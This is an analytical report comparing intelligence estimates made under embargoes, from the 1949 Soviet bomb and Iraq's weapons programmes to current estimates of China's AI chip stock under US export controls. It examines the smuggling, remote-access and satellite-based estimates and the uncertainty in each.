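The export controls also made intelligence gathering harder. Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, had placed a large order for vacuum pumps shortly before the United States stopped their export. The order was a clue to what Soviet industry couldn't yet make. Lowenhaupt is unsure whether the controls slowed the atomic programme at all, but he is confident that they pushed Soviet-bloc factories into making a wider range of equipment. American officials would have had more trouble tracking that equipment than orders placed in New York.

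### The estimate of July 1949

The usual explanation for why analysts failed to foresee the Soviet bomb, that they underestimated the Soviet supply of uranium ore, fits 1947 much better than 1949. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. The agency raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets might have by 1955 to a maximum of 20 if they built the first in 1953, or 50 if they built it in 1950. It did not change its estimate of when they would build the first bomb.

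By July 1949 the analysts had found most of the missing ore. A State Department note accompanying that month's estimate put the Soviet stock at 1,325 to 2,150 tons of oxide, with another 570 to 850 tons arriving each year. More than 80% of the new supply came from outside the Soviet Union, nearly all of it from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The new supply works out to roughly 40 to 60 tons of uranium a month, close to what the calcium had implied two years before. Production had probably grown since 1947, so the match doesn't prove that the calcium figure was right at the time. But a shortage of ore could no longer explain why a Soviet bomb would take until 1953.

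The analysts had turned their attention to reactors. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually heavy water or very pure graphite. The analysts had proof that the Soviets were making heavy water, and calculated that there wouldn't be enough for a bomb before mid-1951. They had not heard even a rumour of reactor-grade graphite, but they did not rule it out, and kept mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb. The plutonium for the first Soviet test came from a graphite reactor in the Urals, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

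Spying also helped the Soviets, though CIA analysts believed until at least 1950 that it had not. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents about the test, credits espionage with saving the Soviet programme a year or two. If so, it accounts for up to half the gap between August 1949 and mid-1953. The rest came from other mistakes, including the assumption that the Soviets would need at least as long for each step as the Americans had.

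After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months. That was true only if measured from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimated range. The test came before that date, which the agency had described to Truman as only remotely possible.

The embargo did make the Soviet bomb harder to build. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, reports that in spring 1945 the Soviet secret police, which ran the mines, could count only 430 tons of available ore. A lack of uranium held the project back in its first years, until deposits in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany came into production. Gordin agrees that the Trust's monopoly significantly hampered the Soviets. The Americans were right that they had denied the Soviets something important, but they overestimated how long this would delay the bomb.

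### Finding the test in the air

On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet test, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. A nuclear explosion in the open air creates radioactive atoms that drift for thousands of miles, and a laboratory can tell from their proportions roughly when they formed. When the plane landed, technicians found radioactivity on the filters. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111.

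An early report, published in Atomic Archive's *Report of Surveilance*, listed a nuclear test as one of four possible causes, alongside a volcano and stray gas from the American plant at Hanford. More flights, including British ones near Scotland, collected more dust, and the US Navy tested rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Laboratories found that the material came from a plutonium bomb that had exploded in the last days of August. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. Three days before the announcement, according to Burr, CIA analysts issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

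This evidence didn't depend on trade, inspectors or agents, and the Soviet government couldn't easily suppress it without giving up tests in the atmosphere. Stalin seems not to have known that the system existed. He had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme. Yet Soviet leaders had hinted at having a bomb before they had one. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to be a secret. The Soviet Union first exaggerated its progress and later hid it, and a rival under an embargo has reasons to do both.

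The filters were in place because some officials had distrusted the forecasts. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a detection system to prevent what he called an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and the army gave the job to its air force in September 1947. The first network was running routinely by the spring of 1949, only a few months before the test. It could detect a bomb only after it exploded, so it gave the Americans no information about the preceding four years of work, when they might have changed their plans.

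### What inspectors found in Iraq

Before the Gulf War of 1991, outsiders made a similar mistake about Iraq. The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared research reactors and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq secretly developed several ways to enrich uranium, partly at the same complex the inspectors visited. One method used large electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had before the United States abandoned the technique as wasteful. Western governments watched mainly for purchases of centrifuge parts, so they could easily miss a method that needed few of them. In June 1991, UN inspectors photographed the equipment leaving a military site on lorries while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq had probably been within a few years of a bomb.

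The UN placed an embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after it invaded Kuwait. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 kept the embargo in place until inspectors confirmed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The promise of an end to sanctions helped inspectors gain access, and they worked in Iraq for more than seven years while it was under one of the strictest embargoes in modern history. They removed all its weapon-usable nuclear material by early 1994 and oversaw the destruction of hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995, and inspectors demolished its main biological weapons factory the following year.

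Iraq also lied and blocked searches throughout, though Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In December 1998 the UN withdrew its inspectors shortly before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq over its lack of cooperation, and Iraq did not let the inspectors return for almost four years. The embargo had by then been in force for eight years, so the inspectors lost access because the bargain around it collapsed.

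### The October 2002 estimate

American intelligence agencies had relied heavily on the UN inspectors, and after the inspectors left they had few sources of their own inside Iraq. In October 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise a war, the agencies produced a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. The agencies estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, but admitted that they had little specific information about it.

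After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. The group reported in September 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and never restarted it. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year, and there was no credible sign that it had resumed production. The group found only some chemical shells from before 1991. But it concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to resume at least some of this work once sanctions ended, and that he had deliberately left some doubt about his weapons, largely to deter Iran.

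In March 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons. Much of the case for biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about working on mobile laboratories. An American intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports from him before the war without ever questioning him itself.

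The nuclear case depended heavily on aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them abroad, and the CIA judged that they were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were a poor fit for centrifuges and a good fit for artillery rockets, which turned out to be their purpose. The embargo made this harder to judge because it also barred Iraq from buying rocket parts. Iraq would have hidden the purchase whichever explanation was true, so analysts could infer almost nothing from the secrecy.

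For chemical weapons, analysts relied partly on satellite pictures of suspected storage sites. In 2002 they saw more tanker trucks there than before, of a kind Iraq had once used to support chemical weapons, and concluded that Iraq was moving weapons. The commission found that the United States had also been taking more pictures of those sites, which alone could have produced the increase in sightings.

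### How much the missing inspectors mattered

The Robb-Silberman commission blamed both a lack of good information and bad analysis. The inspections that resumed in Iraq in November 2002 give some idea of how much each mattered. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out more than 200 inspections and reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It thought the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges and had established that documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. Other UN inspectors had looked for chemical and biological weapons at sites suggested by American intelligence and found no stockpiles.

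The inspectors corrected much of the nuclear error in about 100 days, and they would probably have prevented it if they had never left. But the American government did not withdraw its estimate, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. Even without inspectors in Iraq, the Energy Department's specialists had reached the right conclusion about the tubes from their dimensions and materials.

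The loss of inspectors should mainly have made the agencies less certain, which in the earlier model means a higher variance. It doesn't explain why they expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, or why most of their mistakes were overestimates. The commission traced that to assumptions that analysts had stopped questioning. Analysts had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and caught it lying afterwards, so they in effect required proof that it had disarmed, and treated a lack of evidence for weapons as a sign of successful hiding.

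The Soviet case also combined poor access with poor analysis. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* calls the Soviet Union an extremely difficult target, and even better analysts wouldn't have known when the first reactor started. But the calcium evidence was detailed, came from a well-placed source and agreed with wartime aerial photographs of the factory. Steury recounts that six days after Truman's announcement, Willard Machle, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence, blamed the failure on ore estimates based entirely on geological reasoning.

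### Trusting the barrier and mistrusting silence

These cases suggest two biases. Analysts who trust a barrier assume that the rival has only what the barrier lets through, and they discount evidence that it has found another source, so their estimates are too low. Analysts who expect deception may treat the absence of evidence as a sign of concealment, which makes their estimates too high.

Basic probability shows how much silence ought to count. Let p be the chance, before looking, that a country has secret weapons, and let d be the chance that a search would find solid evidence if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance becomes:

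p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 50%. An agency watching from outside might have a d of 20%, and finding nothing should lower its estimate to 44%. With inspectors on the ground, d might be 80%, and finding nothing should lower the estimate to 17%. Finding nothing never raises the estimate in this formula, because good concealment only brings d closer to zero. The exception would be if disarmed countries reliably produced proof that they had disarmed. Many officials expected Iraq to do this, but it had destroyed its weapons in secret in 1991 and couldn't document much of what it had done.

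The starting estimate matters a great deal. An analyst who was 90% sure in 1998 that Iraq had weapons, and whose d was 20%, should still have been 88% sure after finding nothing. Given Iraq's record, 90% was not absurd, so a high estimate in 2002 was defensible. The agencies' worse mistakes were treating weak evidence as confirmation and giving too little weight to what the inspectors found that winter.

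Two famous failures can't show how often either bias occurs, because people remember these estimates for being badly wrong, while correct forecasts about isolated countries attract much less attention. Gordin notes that in 1964 the United States announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it took place, but few people outside the field have heard of that forecast.

They also cannot separate the effect of a barrier from what analysts already thought of the rival. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) points out that American scientists and officials believed during the Second World War that Germany's bomb project was well ahead of their own. American intelligence discovered in 1944 that it was far behind. Many of the same people then underestimated the Soviet Union, although they could see little of either country's programme. They admired German science and looked down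 on Soviet industry, and these attitudes may have influenced their forecasts as much as their beliefs about uranium did.

Intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991, and the memory of that mistake helped push them to overestimate the programs in 2002. An agency's most recent mistake may therefore be a better guide to the direction of its next one than the embargo is.

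## How chip controls affect estimates of China's computing power

Analysts who count China's AI chips have better data than those who tried to forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb, because many of the chips still appear in public companies' accounts. For the rest, they rely on indictments, news reports and much guesswork. In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up all four channels and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, roughly 14% of the approximately 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

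| Channel | Estimate, in H100e | 90% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 7.0 |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.7 |

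### The evidence for each channel

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because it comes from company accounts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) splits Nvidia's revenue among chip models using executives' comments to investors, then divides it by chip prices. Models that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market make up about 86% of China's legal total, so an analyst who knows how many H20s Nvidia sold also knows how many China bought. The main exception is the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide and could still sell to China until October 2022. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers got about 198,000 A100s, equivalent to 62,000 H100e, and attributes most of the width of the legal interval to uncertainty about that number.

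Two Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C, make up 78% of the domestic total. Nine smaller companies supply the rest, led by Alibaba's chip division, T-Head. ChinaTalk takes many of these numbers from company reports, and analysts can also check Huawei's output against its supplies of silicon and memory. Part of the uncertainty comes from converting chip counts into H100e. The specifications that You et al. found for versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a difference of more than 40%. The interval doesn't account for chips that perform worse in use than on paper.

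*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk started with that figure and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025. A single court case can change such an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers.

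Remote access is the largest channel and has some of the weakest evidence. ChinaTalk began with reports of data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, the most important being a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It added ranges for other countries from tender documents and news reports, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered clusters. It also asked the four biggest American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Remote access would be easier to track than smuggling, because most of the renting is legal and the cloud companies have customer records. A rule requiring them to report could greatly improve the estimate.

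Rented chips may also be worth less to China than chips it owns, because the host country can cut off access. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use them for large training runs, arguing that data takes too long to travel. That doubt seems overstated, since a company can train a model entirely inside one foreign data centre.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

ChinaTalk got the interval for its total by adding up the four lower bounds, then the four upper bounds. This is correct only if the errors are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the interval should be about 1.8 million H100e wide instead of 3.1 million.

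The shares of variance below are rough estimates for each channel and assume that the errors are independent. In a bell curve, a 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide. The interval for smuggling is 1.15 million H100e wide, so its standard deviation is about 350,000 H100e.

| Channel | Standard deviation, in H100e | Share of total compute | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 53,000 | 16% | 1% |
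| Chips made in China | 164,000 | 32% | 9% |
| Smuggled chips | 350,000 | 16% | 43% |
| Remote access | 365,000 | 36% | 47% |

Legal purchases and smuggling account for almost equal shares of the estimated total, but smuggling contributes about 43 times as much variance. Perfect information about legal sales would reduce the standard deviation of the total only from 534,000 to 531,000, while perfect information about remote access would reduce it to about 390,000.

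These shares are only a rough guide because the intervals aren't symmetric. The smuggling interval extends more than three times as far above the estimate as below it. Using skewed distributions for smuggling and remote access hardly changes the shares, though it raises the mean of the total by about 100,000 H100e.

The assumption that errors in the smuggling and remote access estimates are independent is harder to defend. A cloud company in Malaysia may rent its Nvidia chips to Chinese customers or ship them to China, so some errors will offset each other. Others, such as underestimating Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia chips, will push both estimates in the same direction. The intervals for both channels also depend on one analyst's judgment of which inputs are plausible, and another analyst might reasonably have chosen wider ranges.

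### Two ways of counting smuggled chips

Smugglers have to divert chips from a legitimate supply chain and then sell them in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates smuggling in two ways, from chips that go missing abroad and from the market inside China.

To estimate how many chips go missing, Epoch AI collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, with computing power equivalent to 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that computing power. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

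Neither case proves that all the chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers arriving there, though prosecutors seem to think that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then subtracts roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting and divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists or the authorities discover.

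The estimate depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light, and the evidence for that rate is weak. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, although a footnote to the same report gives the top of the range as 60%. In a simplified version of the calculation, three-quarters of the Supermicro compute, half of the Megaspeed compute and all of the rest come to about 190,000 H100e, or about 153,000 after taking off 20%. The true total is then about 610,000 if the detection rate is 25%, 1.5 million if it is 10%, and 190,000 if it is 80%. The full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every input, gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone could account for nearly all of that spread.

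The estimate from inside China multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, so vendors can advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. Each might sell 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months after the H20 ban of April 2025, Epoch AI raised the upper figure to 40,000 because the Financial Times had found a vendor that sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors like these, and scales up the total to include the rest. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

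Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips, and got 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end would mean that most smuggling has already led to an indictment or at least an investigation, while the high end would mean that smugglers supplied most of the AI compute inside China.

Averaging the two estimates produced a narrower interval than either had alone, which is reasonable only if their errors are largely unrelated. But five of the smuggling cases appear on both lists, and some of the chips that the Financial Times reported on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

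### How the smuggling estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist developed the vendor method that Epoch AI later adapted. The Wall Street Journal had reported about 70 sellers in July 2024, so they assumed between roughly half and twice that number, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give 75 vendors selling about 1,560 chips a year each, for a total of 118,000. They also assigned a 20% chance to a second smuggling route operating alongside the first, in which smugglers run real cloud companies as fronts, order up to 100,000 chips a year for each, and divert at least 40% of them. Their full model gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, but the top of the 90% interval is about 45 times the bottom.

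As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for chips under US export controls. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. Some of the listings were probably fake, and the largest deals are unlikely to appear on public websites, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

Epoch AI compared its results with both earlier estimates, year by year.

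| Year and estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more on the chips' power than on their number. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more compute, because it thinks that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each worth roughly 2.5 H100 equivalents. For 2024, ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100 equivalent, while Epoch AI assumes that about a third of them were older, weaker A100s.

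The three medians are within a factor of two of each other, which is somewhat reassuring. But Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on the CNAS model and used many of the same news stories, so a mistake in that shared evidence would affect all three estimates.

### Working back from what China's AI needs

Counting chips by channel can miss a channel that nobody knows about. An estimate based on what Chinese companies do with their chips should include every chip in use, however it arrived. ChinaTalk published such an estimate, by a different writer, the day after its count by channel. Both estimates came to 2.8 million H100e, and the two writers did not compare numbers until both had finished.

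ChinaTalk first estimates how much computing power China needs for inference. It adds up the needs of chatbots, business software, recommendation algorithms, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and gets 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business use is the largest item, at about 50,000 H100e, assuming that Chinese firms need about 40% as much as American ones. Chips that serve users are often idle at night or kept free for surges in traffic, so ChinaTalk assumes they are busy 55% of the time, which raises the total to about 431,000 H100e.

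The training estimate starts from DeepSeek's statement that its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours. ChinaTalk raises this by half because it suspects Chinese companies understate their computing, then estimates how many training runs other companies do. The total is about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips work for four months a year at 80% of capacity, each provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. Adding inference brings the total to roughly 558,000 H100e.

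In the final step, ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing the 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million. Assuming 30% instead would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million. The 20% comes from conversations and from figures that other people have suggested, so the close match with the count by channel is mostly luck.

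The last step also seems to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for work and training chips that sit unused for eight months of the year. If 20% is the share of chips in use at any moment, the calculation should start from the computing power in use, which is 237,000 H100e for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives only about 1.4 million H100e.

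The two estimates may also cover different chips. ChinaTalk describes the 20% as a share of every chip China has bought, but more than a third of the count by channel is chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The share in use will probably change over time, too. If inference grew fivefold in 2026 and the share stayed at 20%, China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year, four times its estimated stock. Companies would presumably use their idle chips first, which would raise the share.

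The demand estimate is still useful for ruling out extreme answers. It implies that if China had 10 million H100e, it would be using less than 6% of them. If China had only 600,000, nearly all of them would have to be installed and assigned to work, which is hard to believe for a country that has been buying chips so quickly. But the method can't show whether smugglers brought in 300,000 H100e or a million, because changing the assumed share in use by a few percentage points would account for the difference.

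### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own total, but interpreting it requires knowing how the government counts operations. In June 2026, Xinhua reported that China had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent" computing power at the end of 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. An H100 can do just under one petaflop at 16 bits and twice as much at 8 bits, so the official total converts to about 1.6 million H100e. Assuming that the total counted 8-bit operations would halve that estimate.

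Comparing different years can be even more misleading. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), its report on the country's digital development, gives a total of 280,000 petaflops for the end of 2024, but it counts 32-bit operations and covers all kinds of computing. Someone who compared that figure with the one for 2025 might conclude that China's AI compute had grown almost sixfold in a year.

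The official total presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's other three channels, which add up to 1.82 million H100e, or 1.36 million without smuggled chips. The official figure falls between the two, and the estimate for domestic chips is uncertain enough to explain the gap in either direction, so it is impossible to tell whether the government counts smuggled chips.

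The comparison with the demand estimate depends on whether that estimate includes rented compute. If it covers only chips in China, the official total implies that about 35% of them are in use, above ChinaTalk's upper limit of 30%. If it also covers about a million H100e of rented compute, the share in use falls to 21%, very close to the assumed share.

The official total has grown fast enough to raise doubts about it. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives the industry ministry's figure for the end of June 2025 as 788 exaflops, or 788,000 petaflops. If the ministry was also counting 16-bit operations, China added about 800,000 H100e in the next six months, whereas You and colleagues estimate Huawei's output for all of 2025 at 530,000. China may have installed chips it had bought earlier, or the two agencies may count different things. *China's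 Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) gives the ministry's figure for March 2026, which is at least consistent with the December total.

Beijing may not have a precise count either. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reported that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, a little over half the official total if both figures use the same format.

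Outsiders have verified less than half of the computing power that the ministry reported for June 2025. The data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* include Chinese clusters with a combined 359 exaflops in July 2025. That is the only monthly figure for China after December 2024, while the American figures continue without a break.

Despite these problems, the official total gives some support to an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025. It can't narrow the range much further, and it gives no information about remote access, which causes nearly half of the variance.

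### What the controls changed

Controls have arguably made China's compute harder to estimate by moving some chip purchases from the best-measured channel, legal sales, to the worst-measured, smuggling. Nobody smuggles a chip they can buy openly, so the controls are responsible for all of the smuggling. If Chinese companies had bought those 452,000 H100e legally, and the estimate had the same relative error as estimates of other legal purchases, the interval would be about 170,000 H100e wide instead of 1.15 million.

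Estimates of chip smuggling into China rose sharply after the rules tightened. In October 2023, the month BIS banned the A800 and H800, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or possibly a few thousand. Grunewald and Fist gave even odds at the time that the number would exceed 12,500 in 2024, but they later estimated it at about 140,000. Demand for AI chips was growing everywhere, so tighter rules explain only part of the increase. Without controls, however, the extra demand would have appeared in Nvidia's sales figures.

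It is harder to say how much the H20 ban of April 2025 added to smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds. Most of the remaining growth came from smugglers switching to Blackwells, which they would probably have done without the ban. Chinese companies had also been smuggling chips better than the H20 throughout 2024, when they could still buy H20s legally.

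The controls only partly explain the other channels. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and Chinese companies with customers abroad would have rented some computing power there even without the controls. Beijing's limits on purchases have also kept legal sales down since the US ban.

The best argument on the other side is that China would have bought far more chips without the controls, and the total for many well-counted chips can be as uncertain as the total for a few badly counted ones. The width of the interval for legal purchases is 38% of the estimate. At that relative error, the interval for about 3 million H100e of legal purchases would be as wide as the one for smuggling.

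China might have come fairly close to buying that many. It accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the A800 and H800 were legal, according to You and colleagues. Their estimates of Hopper and Blackwell sales to other countries total about 10.7 million H100e through October 2025. With the same 19% share, China would have bought roughly 2 million H100e if Nvidia couldn't increase production, or 2.5 million if it could. The interval for those purchases would be 0.8 to 0.95 million wide, only somewhat narrower than the 1.15 million for smuggling. The share is a guess, since nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have spent on chips without restrictions.

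Unrestricted sales might also have been harder to count than the actual legal sales, which were mostly of models made for China. Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought the same H100s and Blackwells as everyone else, and analysts would have had to estimate China's share, as they do for the A100. If the width of the interval for unrestricted sales had been around 50% of the estimate, instead of 38%, the interval would have been about as wide as the one for smuggling is now. But Chinese buyers would have had no reason to hide their purchases by going through companies in other countries, so Nvidia's figures for China would have been more reliable.

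The controls clearly made estimates of China's chip stock more uncertain in percentage terms, but the uncertainty in the absolute number of chips may have changed much less. The rules in force until April 2025 reduced visibility relatively little where they led buyers to choose chips designed for the Chinese market, and more where they led buyers to use smugglers.

Which kind of uncertainty matters depends on the decision. An official who wants to know whether the controls work needs a good estimate of the share of chips that get through, which has become difficult to produce. An official who plans for the worst case might still prefer smuggling to open sales, because the top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggling is 1.35 million H100e, well below what China might have bought openly. That advantage could disappear if the controls also lead Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, because the top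 of the range for remote access is another 1.8 million H100e.

### What the US government may know

All of these estimates use public evidence, and the US government may have better estimates. It can demand records from chip and cloud companies, and its intelligence agencies may have sources in China. ChinaTalk hopes that the government already has a credible secret figure.

The US government may not have a clear picture of China's computing power. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist wrote that BIS didn't have a clear picture of the scale of smuggling. It had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly limited what it could investigate inside China. Grunewald and Fist recommended making export control enforcement a top priority for the intelligence agencies, which suggests they didn't think it already was. The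 Commerce Department's public estimate of Huawei's output in 2025, 200,000 chips, was only a quarter of the figure that You and colleagues settled on, though the department may have left out chips with foreign parts.

Officials sometimes learn about smuggling well before the public does. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the suspected front company long before the indictment revealed the scheme. In the meantime, anyone relying on public evidence missed the largest smuggling case yet known.

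## Hardware evidence that does not depend on sales records

A data centre needs a large building, cooling and a lot of electricity, wherever its chips came from. Making the chips also leaves traces at the factories, and anyone who obtains a chip can take it apart. Analysts use this evidence to check their counts of legal and smuggled chips. Much of it would still be available if American sales ended completely, though some of it depends on sales estimates more than it seems to.

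### Measuring a data centre by its cooling

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI finds the equipment in satellite photographs, counts the units and their fans, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The calculation then goes:

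IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

compute = number of chips × H100e per chip

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting, and the power per chip includes a share of the power used by the server and network around it.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, applies this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone because it has too few cooling towers for AI servers, whose power density tends to be more than ten times the industry average. The four finished buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts (MW) of IT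 power.

Three of the four were running by August 2026, with cooling for about 224 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lowers that figure to 170 MW by assuming that 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the whole Horinger development area. That would power 113,000 Huawei chips at about 1.5 kilowatts each. Cottier and Bye think about 105,000 of them are Ascend 910Cs, each worth 0.76 H100e, and the rest are older 910Bs. The estimated total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

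| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

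The power estimate is the most reliable part of the calculation. Epoch AI thinks its figures for IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For a Google site in Omaha, its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in the permit. The estimate can still be far off if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

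If power were the only source of error, the top of a 90% interval would be about 2.4 times the bottom. At Horinger the top is 3.9 times the bottom, presumably because of uncertainty about what is in the racks. The 76% figure is an average for an area that also includes ordinary data centres. The site would have about 107,000 H100e if the AI buildings were full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

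Photographs don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation, so the compute figure isn't fully independent of sales data. The compute estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and with Epoch AI's usual allowance for servers and networking, 170 MW would run about 140,000 of them. Huawei is unlikely to fill its own showcase site with Nvidia chips, but at other Chinese sites an analyst could easily underestimate the compute by assuming the chips are domestic.

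### What satellite images miss

Satellite images suggest that the Horinger buildings are operating. Satellites often record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured ghost images in the picture. Cottier and Bye saw these on the cooling towers, and what looked like water vapour above one of them. This shows that the cooling is on, but not how hard the chips are working, because a building full of mostly idle chips could look much the same as a busy one.
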